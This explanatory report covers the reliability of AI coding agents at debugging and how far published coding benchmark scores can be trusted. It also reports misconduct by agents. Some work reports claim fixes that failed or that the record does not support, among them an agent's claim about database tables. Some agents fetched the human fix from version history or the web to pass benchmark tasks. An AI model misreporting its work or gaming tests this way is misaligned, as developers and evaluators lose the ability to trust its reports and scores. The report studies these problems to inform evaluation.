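# Judging how reliably AI models debug software, and why they fail on hard problems

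## How an AI agent debugs software, and what makes it reliable

Debugging means finding out why a program behaves incorrectly and changing its code to fix the problem. Programmers have long done this by hand, but they now give much of it to coding agents. A coding agent is a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that repeatedly reads files, runs commands, edits code and checks the results until it submits an answer.

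The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the model's commands, feeds the output back and sets limits on time and money. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a trajectory is the full record of a run, including the model's messages, its commands and their outputs. At the end of a run, the agent submits a patch, which is the set of code changes it proposes. If human developers have already fixed the bug, their fix serves as the reference patch.

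Agents repair many bugs this way and fail on others. Someone choosing a model for hard bugs would like to know beforehand which ones it will repair, but agents often submit good and bad patches with equally confident messages.

### One bug, from report to fix

Suppose a language institute lends books at branches in Berlin and Denver. A librarian in Denver files a bug report saying that the loans page shows books due on 10 June as due on 9 June. She writes, "Maybe just add a day on that page?"

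Most of the real mistakes compared with this case come from *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested three models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. They used a deliberately plain harness with an ordinary command line and little else. Each model tried each task three times, and 243 of the 900 runs failed. The researchers read the failed runs by hand and gave each one label, for the earliest mistake that made it fail.

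The agent starts by reading the librarian's report, and her suggested fix can mislead it, because she knows what she saw but is guessing about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues attribute 27 of the 243 failures to models that followed a stray hint in the report or a leftover note in the code. In one case, the bug concerned an ROC curve, a plot of how well a classifier separates two groups, and the person reporting it suggested capping a threshold at 1. Gemini 3 Pro included the cap in its patch. The human developers instead set the threshold to infinity, because the curve has to start at the origin whatever the scores are. An agent that misreads a report probably won't notice at this stage, because it hasn't run any code and has no error messages to check its reading against.

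Next the agent tries to reproduce the failure, usually with a short script. Here the script sets the clock to Denver time, lends a book due on 10 June and prints the date on the loans page, which comes out as 9 June. If the agent had left the clock on Berlin time, the page would have shown the right date, and a careful agent would see that it had not yet reproduced the bug. A script that reproduces only part of the bug is worse, because the agent will use it to judge its own repair and is unlikely to notice anything the script leaves out.

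The next step is localization, finding the code that causes the failure. The loans page shows the wrong date because of how the program saves a loan. It turns the due date into a moment in time, midnight universal time (UTC) at the start of 10 June. That moment is 2 a.m. on 10 June in Berlin but 6 p.m. on 9 June in Denver, so the page shows the 9th in Denver. The saving code is the root cause, the code that must be wrong for the failure to occur. A harness can help with this search. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes one with a tool that records which lines and values come up while the reproduction test runs, and another that shows which paths through the program lead to a suspect piece of code.

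Now suppose that the part of the program that renews loans does the same faulty conversion in a different file. An agent that stops looking after it finds the first place will fix only half the bug, and it won't discover this unless a test renews a loan. Jiang and colleagues saw this in a task that called for a new option on every kind of database constraint in Django, a framework for building websites. The models changed the core classes but missed one in a separate folder for the PostgreSQL database. Still, only 17 of the 243 failures (7%) began at localization. That figure may be low partly because of the tasks, since human engineers had estimated that 91 of the 100 would take an hour or less to fix.

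The models failed most often at choosing a repair, in 90 of the 243 cases. The institute's program could be repaired in several ways. Adding a day on the loans page would correct the date in Denver but break it in Berlin, where books due on the 10th would now show the 11th. Storing the due date as a plain date, with no time attached, is better, but the loans already in the database and every part of the program that reads the stored value would have to change too. A patch that changed only the saving code would pass the agent's script but break the nightly reminder emails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a similar mistake in Astropy, a library for astronomers. It changed the code for writing tables to allow extra header rows but didn't update the reading code, so the library crashed when reading its own output.

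Patching code early may contribute to agents' failures. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that the more an agent patched code in its first ten steps, the fewer tasks it solved, with a correlation of −0.78 across agents. This doesn't prove that slowing an agent down would help, because weak agents may also happen to be hasty.

Editing errors accounted for only 4 of these models' 243 failures. In one of the four, GPT-5 had found the cause of a bug in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and tried to insert the correct line with a text-replacement command. The search pattern matched nothing, so the command left the file unchanged, but it reported no error. When the tests kept failing, GPT-5 treated the fix itself as wrong and switched to a worse one. Checking the file would have exposed the problem. Some harnesses guard against this kind of error. The one in *Kozuchi Agent*, for example,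 ties each edit to the line it expects to find. How often such mechanical problems cause a run to fail seems to depend on the setup. *Pairing Matters* (2026), which compares different combinations of models and lightweight harnesses, attributes 82 of 1,100 failed runs to a breakdown in the exchange between the model and its environment.

After editing the code, the agent reruns its script and any tests the project already has. A benchmark then runs two groups of tests that the agent never sees. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass on the new code. For example, one might lend a book in Denver and check that the result is 10 June. Pass-to-pass tests already passed on the old code and must still pass, such as one that lends a book in Berlin and checks for the same date. The add-a-day patch passes the Denver test but fails the Berlin one, so the whole run counts as failed, as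 it would after any failure in either group.

An agent can test its patch diligently and still miss bugs that the hidden tests catch. Among the failed runs in *SWE-Next* (2026), 86.0% had executed at least one test command and 67.2% had run a reproduction script, though strict rules about what an agent may submit probably raise both figures. Hidden tests can also reject correct patches, which Jiang and colleagues judged had happened in 40 of their 243 failures. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro passed a setting to Python as two separate items, where the reference patch joined them into one. Python accepts either form, but the test accepted only the joined one.

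Finally, the agent writes a work report describing what it changed, checked and achieved. Suppose it writes, "Due dates are now correct at all branches. All tests pass." If it missed the renewal code, the second sentence is true and the first is false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from recorded conversations between developers and agents. A user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and said the tables would now exist when needed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent discovered only when challenged that its routine discarded every database command it was supposed to run, because each block of commands began with a comment. In a separate sample of 435 work reports, 37.24% contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or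 did not support.

In the last step for the institute, a human developer reads the patch, perhaps tries a renewal, and accepts the patch or sends it back.

Some evidence suggests that most failed runs show signs of trouble along the way. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) covers 47 failed runs, on tasks that the agent solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. In 40 of them, an explicit failure signal appeared after the first edit. In the other seven, the agent failed silently, usually by submitting a patch that did not resolve the issue. The step that decided the failure tended to come early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. Even when a signal appears, the agent may misread it, as GPT-5's lost edit shows.

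### Capability and reliability

An agent that fixes the due-date bug once has shown that it can, but a reliable agent also fixes it on the next run, and still fixes it if the librarian writes "loans seem to run out the evening before". When a reliable agent does fail, it fails on the kind of bug one would expect to be hard.

A model can be more consistent from run to run than another and still solve fewer tasks. In the runs that Jiang and colleagues collected, Gemini 3 Pro solved 69 of the 100 tasks in all three runs and only 7 in one or two of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mixed results on 16 tasks. Yet Claude failed fewer runs in total, 70 against Gemini's 82, and solved more tasks at least once. The 16 tasks with mixed results account for at least 16 of Claude's failures. That leaves at most 54, enough for 18 tasks that it never solved, so it solved at least 82 tasks at least once,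 compared with 76 for Gemini. Retrying after a failed run was therefore seldom worth the money with Gemini, but more often worth it with Claude. Three runs per task provide little evidence for ranking models, and researchers have more formal measures for the purpose, such as pass@k (the share of tasks solved in at least one of k runs) and pass^k (the share solved in all k).

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but reliability rose only a little. Its definition of reliability comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers ask whether a system behaves the same way each time, copes with changed conditions and fails predictably, and how much damage its failures do. Smaller models were often as consistent as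 larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task. The models coped well when the researchers deliberately made their tools fail, but many still had trouble when the instructions were merely reworded.

One benchmark tested web research and file handling, and the other tested simulated customer service. Neither tested debugging, so the size of the gap may well differ for software. The gap is still reason enough not to infer reliability from a capability score.

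How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how closely people supervise it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. At the institute, a developer who reads every patch can use such an agent, but nobody should let it change the loans database unsupervised overnight.

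### Three kinds of self-report

Much of what people hear about coding agents comes from somebody describing their own work or product, and the term "self-report" covers three quite different things.

A model's report about its work is the easiest to check because it concerns a single run and can be compared with the patch and the trajectory. The report's accuracy is separate from the quality of the work. Yang and colleagues note that an agent can accurately describe an unfinished job or misdescribe a successful one.

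A laboratory's report about its model covers many tasks, which the laboratory has usually chosen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of September 2026, contains both a slogan, "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and a measurement, a score of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. That is decent evidence that the models can do hard engineering when experts use them, but weak evidence about how often they would find the institute's date bug.

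Developers' reports of the help they received are another kind of evidence. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, describes Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) as the first model whose default result in Anthropic's coding tool was generally right, and credits Claude Fable 5.2 with many fixes and features across eight software releases in three weeks. Anyone can inspect those releases, but they reflect Willison's extensive programming experience and years of thinking about the backlog of problems, as well as the model's work. The list of releases also leaves out failed attempts.

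The kinds of evidence can also overlap. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it reported testers' remarks that the model could work out the fix for a complex bug spanning several systems. These were developers' impressions, but Anthropic selected them. A year later, Willison thinks they held up.

### Why every result needs a model's name on it

In December 2026 the strongest models open to the public are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 models, all of which became generally available in November. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) puts Astra slightly behind Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to the public on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*) and the cheaper Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November.

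Research lags behind new model releases. Jiang and colleagues picked the strongest model from each of three families on a public leaderboard as of 1 December 2025. Opus 4.5 had come out a week earlier, and Anthropic's testers said it brought tasks within reach that had been nearly impossible for Sonnet 4.5, the Claude model in the study. The failure counts above come from Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, so although they are a good guide to what can go wrong in a run, they don't reliably indicate how often it goes wrong with Fable 5.2.

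A newer model can be worse in some respects. On the web-research tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used, some of the most recent models were worse than their predecessors at telling their own successes from their failures.

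## What published coding scores show about a model

When a laboratory releases a model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark scores, and many buyers use these tables to choose a model. A score of 80% means that the model, running in a particular harness, passed the tests on 80% of a particular set of tasks. It does not necessarily mean that the model will fix four out of five of a buyer's own bugs, because how well the score predicts that depends on where the tasks came from and how good the tests are.

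### How old code changes become benchmark tasks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the pattern for many later coding benchmarks. Its tasks come from pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review and merge if they approve. Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the makers gathered merged pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, along with the issues these requests resolved, and kept only the requests that also changed the project's tests.

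Suppose the language institute's loans program had been one of those projects. The agent would get the librarian's report and the code as it stood just before the human fix. The tests the developers wrote for their fix would become the fail-to-pass tests, and some older tests would become the pass-to-pass tests. This method produces realistic tasks with little work, but the developers wrote the fail-to-pass tests to check their own fix. If they had added a function called `branch_date` and their tests called it by name, an agent that repaired the bug without creating `branch_date` would fail.

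Many of the original tasks had problems like this. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Most of those 500 tasks are small repairs to famous projects. Brand and Denain report that Django alone accounts for nearly half of them, and that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. The reviewers estimated that 39% would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% less than an hour. In the quickest group, the human fix changed five lines on average. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can fix small, clearly described bugs in Python code it has probably seen before, but much weaker evidence of how well it would debug a private program like the institute's.

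### Who ran the test, how, and on what

To interpret a score, a reader first needs to know who ran the model and in which harness. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified for its R1-0528 model (2025), using a harness called Agentless. The research group Epoch AI ran the same model in its own harness and got 33%. Brand and Denain, who give both figures, add that some models often failed to call the tools in Epoch's harness, and that developers optimize their models for some harnesses more than others. For a buyer, the more useful score is the one from the harness closer to what they will use.

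A model's score also depends on its effort setting, which controls how much it reasons as it works. The code-editor company Cursor tests models on tasks from real sessions in its editor. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 64.2% on these tasks at low effort and 72.9% at maximum effort, while the average cost of a task rose from $5.70 to $18.02. At low effort it came just behind GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, and at every higher setting it scored higher than all its rivals. Laboratories tend to publish the best result they can get. For example, OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra gives each model's maximum score at any effort. Someone who lowers the effort to save money should therefore expect a lower score.

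Two models that look equal on one set of tasks can score very differently on another. In the same OpenAI table, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 73.8% on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of long software engineering tasks, and GPT-6 Astra scores 74.1%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at the command line, Gemini scores 19.1% and Astra scores 57.9%.

It also helps to compare the age of the tasks with the age of the model. If a task and its fix were already public when a laboratory collected its training data, the model may have learned the answer. Researchers call this contamination, and it can raise a score without making the model better at fixing new bugs.

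### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the benchmark. It had at least six software engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a detail of the human fix that a correct patch didn't need, such as the name of a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description never mentioned, such as when a pull request fixed three issues but the task described only one. The remaining 5.1% had assorted problems.

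The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. A model had kept failing these tasks, so they were more likely to have broken tests. The share comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The other 362 may well include more, but the audit did not cover them. Even 16% is well above the 5–10% that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier, after checking 40 tasks that five leading agents had all failed.

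Flaws on this scale matter most when models score near the maximum. If no agent could honestly pass those 82 tasks, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. A model can exceed such a limit by reproducing a fix from its training data. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that such a parameter was introduced around version 4.1.

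OpenAI then looked for contamination in other models, including other laboratories'. It used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with 15 turns to draw out what they had retained. All three reproduced fixes or exact details of the descriptions for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the old and new lines of code when given only a task's identifier. GPT-5 had been given the answers and its prompts might have revealed some of them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

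This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the benchmark in training. It doesn't show how much of any model's score came from memory, and a model that can recite a fix might have been able to work it out anyway. But OpenAI judged that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, so it stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

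### What happened to SWE-bench Pro

The data company Scale AI had launched SWE-bench Pro five months earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Scale AI, 2025) described the benchmark as harder, more varied and resistant to contamination, with code that models had not yet seen. The public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, and the best score on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score is Anthropic's own result for Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*.

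In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described a similar audit of the newer benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed them in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task with access to its code, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

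The audit found four kinds of flaw:

- Some tests enforced details of the code that the description didn't specify.
- Some descriptions left out requirements that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Some descriptions pointed toward the wrong behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two.
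- Some tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass.

Most of these flaws make good patches fail, but tests that check too little let bad patches pass. This makes it hard to correct a score for the flaws, as a rough calculation (this report's, not OpenAI's) shows. A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means about 587 passes and 144 failures. If 30% of the tasks are broken, that is about 219 tasks, which leaves about 512 sound ones.

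The published 80.3% is compatible with a score on sound tasks anywhere from about 72% to 100%. If all 144 failures were among the 219 broken tasks, the model passed every sound task and its score on them is 100%. The score falls to about 72% if the model passed all the broken tasks, because only 368 of its passes were then on sound ones.

Weak tests can't explain all the passes on broken tasks. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers chose weak tests as the problem more often than any other. They counted 249 broken tasks in total, so a model that passed 587 tasks must have passed at least 105 broken ones. At least 36 of those passes were therefore on tasks whose main flaw should have made them harder to pass. In some cases the model may have guessed the unstated requirement, and in others it may have remembered the fix or looked it up.

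Publishing the verdict on each task would let outsiders recalculate the scores. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra (2026) criticizes OpenAI for releasing its findings without these verdicts. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. Another audit, in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, covered the whole benchmark and classified 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, but a task with weak tests is still solvable, so the two audits may disagree less than their figures suggest.

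Some agents pass coding benchmarks by looking up the answers. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported in May 2026 that the company Datacurve had found each project's full version history, including the human fix, in SWE-bench Pro's test environments. A month later, Cursor examined successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the agent had retrieved the fix from the history or the web in 63% of them. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog.

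The fall is much smaller than one might expect from the 63%. Opus 4.8 could apparently solve most of those tasks without the answer, but used it when it was available. The model found the fix during the run, not in its training data, so this isn't contamination, and a tester can prevent it by blocking access to the sources. For this reason, Epoch AI allows no network access in its own runs of the older benchmark, described in *SWE-bench Verified*.

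### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Even sound tests check only what the code does, and maintainers care about more than that. In March 2026 the research organization METR published a study of agents' patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects reviewed 296 patches as they normally would and decided whether they would merge each one. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The AI patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

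Maintainers sometimes reject good patches, so METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by this baseline. If maintainers would accept an agent's patches on 34% of tasks, for example, the adjusted rate is 34 divided by 68, or 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

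After this adjustment, the rate at which maintainers would merge the agents' work averaged 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The baseline is based on 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include the baseline's uncertainty. The adjusted gap also varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so that figure may partly reflect that maintainer's standards.

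METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found a valid patch among the failures on only one. OpenAI's audit suggests that tests reject valid patches more often on the hardest tasks. If so, the true gap is somewhat smaller.

Maintainers rejected patches for different reasons depending on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its patches that passed without properly fixing the issue. Opus 4's patches were hardly more acceptable overall, but many tasks that would previously have ended in failed tests now ended in patches whose only serious problem was poor code quality. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models. Someone who just wants a bug fixed may accept untidy code, but can't use a patch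 that passes the tests and leaves the bug in place.

METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that agents are incapable of satisfying maintainers. The agents submitted their work only once, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise theirs. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks, although METR made things easier for the agents by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The study used one benchmark and one harness, and its newest model was Sonnet 4.5. It gives a good reason not to read a test score as a rate of usable fixes, but the 24 points shouldn't be used to correct Fable 5.2's score.

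### The benchmarks in use in late 2026

The leading laboratories no longer include either SWE-bench set in their main tables. For coding, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2. OpenAI's September table lists Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE, an earlier version of FrontierCode and a private set of database migrations. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, averages three benchmarks into a single index, as its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* explains.

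| Benchmark | Tasks | What it tests | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | Changes to real projects that a maintainer would merge | Anthropic, Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 4.1 | 66 | Command-line work in software, science, security and other fields | OpenAI (4.0), Artificial Analysis (4.1) |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 113 | Long software engineering tasks | OpenAI |
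| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 124 | Questions about how a program's code behaves | Artificial Analysis |

FrontierCode comes closest to addressing METR's question. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built it with more than 20 open-source maintainers, who defined what they would be willing to merge. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that building each task took 40 hours and that the benchmark has 81% fewer false positives than SWE-bench Pro. The 81% figure comes from Cognition itself, which also sells an agent that competes on the benchmark.

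A patch that fails any blocking check gets zero, and one that passes them all gets between 70% and 100%, depending on lesser points. Anthropic reports 49.1% for Fable 5.2. This is an average score, not the share of tasks solved, so the model must have passed all the blocking checks in between 49% and 70% of its attempts.

These benchmarks are harder to cheat on than SWE-bench Pro was. The FrontierCode 2.0 tasks are private, and an attempt scores zero if the agent looked up the original fix. Artificial Analysis applies a similar rule to Terminal-Bench. But most of these benchmarks measure debugging less directly than SWE-bench Verified, where bug fixes made up 87% of the tasks. Judging by their names, Terminal-Bench's tasks include repairing a payments pipeline, but also designing mechanical parts and harmonizing music. A third of the Artificial Analysis index comes from answering questions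 about code, which requires an agent to trace how a program works but not to repair it. The FrontierCode component is probably more useful for judging debugging than the overall index.

The index also changes quickly. It began in May 2026 with a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks, dropped them in June, and reached version 2.1 in November. OpenAI's table uses scores from version 1.4. Since then, Artificial Analysis has replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode and moved to a much harder version of Terminal-Bench, so a score from September can't be compared with one from November, even for the same model.

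### How far laboratories' scores differ from independent ones

Readers can't estimate an independent score by subtracting a standard amount from a laboratory's own. METR notes that Epoch's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than the laboratories', perhaps because Epoch hasn't tuned its harness as much. DeepSeek's figure was nearly 25 points higher than Epoch's. But independent scores can also be higher. The Decoder's report on the Fable 5 launch gives 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, while Cursor got 87.1% with the version history open and 73.0% with it sealed. Access to the answers in the version history made more difference here (14.1 points) than who ran the test (3.8 points).

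A laboratory also decides which results to emphasize. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the best model for software engineering to date. In its own table, Astra leads on Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, but on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1 it is effectively tied with two Claude models, scoring 53.3% against 53.5% for Fable 5 and 53.4% for Opus 5. Astra got that score with an added instruction to write clean, mergeable code. OpenAI discloses this in a footnote and says it did not optimize the instruction for the test. On the Artificial Analysis index, Astra scored 67.0, slightly below Opus 5 at 68.1. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing results that are unfavorable to its model.

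Private benchmarks are harder to assess. Ganhotra gives the example of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched in April 2026 with a reported score of 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE. OpenAI gave no scores for other laboratories' models and didn't explain how it had built or checked the tasks. The previous model scored 68.5%, so GPT-5.5 seems to have improved somewhat, but outsiders can't tell in what way.

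A score on an independent website may not have been measured independently. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, for instance, shows the scores that Cognition produced for each model at the effort setting where it performed best.

In the most useful recent check, *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 tasks in a single harness. Practicing engineers wrote the tasks for the benchmark, and most of the tasks remain private to limit contamination. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap small enough to be noise, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%. The three models rank in the same order on FrontierCode 2.0 in Anthropic's table, with scores of 45.5%, 42.8% and 32.4%.

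That agreement is some reason to trust the order in Anthropic's table, especially because the table puts one of the company's own models well behind OpenAI's. The scores can't be compared directly, because Pigott gives partial credit and chose tasks that are difficult for current models. Pigott also didn't test Fable 5.2, which is at the top of Anthropic's table with 49.1%.

Safeguards can make independent testing even harder. In June 2026 several organizations found they could not fully evaluate Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The model refused some prompts, and its safeguards sent others to the weaker Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis gives a refused attempt zero but scores an attempt normally if another model finishes it, so part of a model's score can come from another model's work. It publishes refusal rates alongside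 the scores, and both are worth checking for anyone debugging security code.

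## Which bugs models find and which they miss

A benchmark score averages over easy and hard bugs, so a developer can't tell from it whether a model will find a particular one. In one study from the autumn of 2026, models found almost every fault in short programs just by reading the code. In another from that autumn, the best models missed more than a quarter of the faulty code behind real failures in large systems.

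### One wrong line in a short program

Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, started with correct Python solutions to 144 puzzles from the programming site LeetCode. They produced up to five faulty copies of each solution, each with a single mistake on one line: a number off by one, a wrong arithmetic operator, a wrong logical condition, a wrong variable, or a fixed answer in place of a calculated one. This gave them 610 faulty programs, most under 20 lines long.

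The researchers gave the agent the puzzle's description and the faulty program, told it that the program contained one bug, and asked it to name the faulty line. The agent saw no failing test. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Qwen 3.8, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). The whole experiment took 65,376 runs.

Given only the source code, Luna found 98.2% of the faults, Qwen 98.8% and Sol 99.9%. Luna and Qwen did worst on off-by-one mistakes and wrong conditions, but still found more than 96% of them.

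The models had probably seen many of these puzzles in training, so the researchers also rewrote every program without changing its behavior. Shortening the variable names to single letters made almost no difference, and neither did adding useless code until a typical program was five times as long. Restructuring loops and adding double negatives lowered accuracy more. On the two sets of rewrites that used both, Luna's accuracy fell by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points and Qwen's by 2.4 and 2.1, while Sol's overall accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

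In these rewrites, a condition like "if the book is overdue" became something like "if it is not true that the book is not overdue". In about 70% of their new errors, Luna and Qwen picked a condition of this kind as the fault, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. Suspecting them was reasonable, because some of the planted faults were an extra or missing "not", but running the program would have shown whether the condition was correct.

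The researchers therefore repeated the test with tools that let the agent run the program or step through it in a debugger, which pauses a program and shows the values of its variables. When they told the agents to use the tools, accuracy on the rewritten programs rose by 2.1 points for Luna and 1.3 for Qwen, eliminating more than 60% of these models' remaining errors. But the runs used 15 to 27 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and cost 3.4 to 5 times as much. Sol's costs rose by a similar factor, but its accuracy did not improve.

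When the tools were optional, the agents opened the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs. Sol and Qwen usually ran a short script instead, and Luna mostly used no tool at all. Luna still gained 1.5 points and Qwen 1.3, so just running the code seems to provide most of the benefit. Choosing a stronger model helped more than either tool. Sol without tools found 99.9% of the faults in the rewritten programs, at about 5 seconds each, while Qwen with the debugger found 99.2% and took almost 6 minutes.

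Daxerer and colleagues warn that these results may not hold for programs with many files, incomplete descriptions or faults spread over several statements. The language institute's due-date bug involves all three.

### Real failures in distributed systems

A distributed system is software that runs on several computers that must work together. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 120 real failures from 11 such systems, including Kubernetes, which manages programs across groups of servers, and the search engine Elasticsearch. Localization was rarely the cause of failure on SWE-bench Verified, but these systems can have millions of lines of code, and a bug is often far from the symptom it produces.

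The agent gets the bug report, any logs that came with it, and the code from before the fix. It has to identify the blocks of code that caused the failure, but it doesn't repair them. Three people created the answer key by independently marking the faulty blocks for each bug, using the human fix as a guide, and then resolving their disagreements. A typical block is four lines long, and 46% of the bugs involve more than one block.

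Three of the benchmark's measures matter most here. File coverage is the share of faulty files that the agent names. Block coverage is the share of faulty blocks that it reaches, and block precision is the share of the blocks it names that are faulty.

Suppose the institute's bug has two faulty blocks, one in the file that saves loans and one in the file that renews them. An agent names the right block in the first file, the wrong block in the second, and a harmless block on the loans page. Its file coverage is 100%, because it named both faulty files. Its block coverage is 50%, and its block precision is 33%.

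The researchers ran 13 models in the same plain harness, three times on each bug. Here are the results for four of them, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets to show how far each average might move with a different sample of similar bugs.

| Model | File coverage | Block coverage | Block precision | Bugs with unstable diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1% [80.8, 91.0] | 72.6% [65.7, 79.3] | 46.0% [40.1, 52.1] | 14 of 120 |
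| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5% [79.1, 89.6] | 71.8% [65.2, 78.2] | 49.0% [43.2, 54.7] | 19 of 120 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 79.2% [73.3, 84.7] | 62.0% [54.8, 69.0] | 49.2% [42.7, 55.8] | 33 of 120 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.7% [60.2, 74.6] | 50.8% [43.1, 58.3] | 54.5% [46.4, 62.2] | 26 of 120 |

All four models found the right file more often than the right block, and about half of the blocks they named were innocent.

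Astra leads Opus 5.5 in block coverage by only 0.8 points, and their intervals almost coincide. Because all the models faced the same bugs, a bug-by-bug comparison can detect a difference even when the intervals overlap. For example, the intervals for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex overlap, but bug by bug GPT-5.5 is ahead by 10.5 points, with an interval of 6.3 to 15.1. Jiang, Liu and colleagues don't give this comparison for Astra and Opus 5.5. But even the narrowest interval they do give is almost 7 points wide, so a lead of 0.8 is no reason to prefer Astra. Pigott couldn't separate these two models in a test of repairs either.

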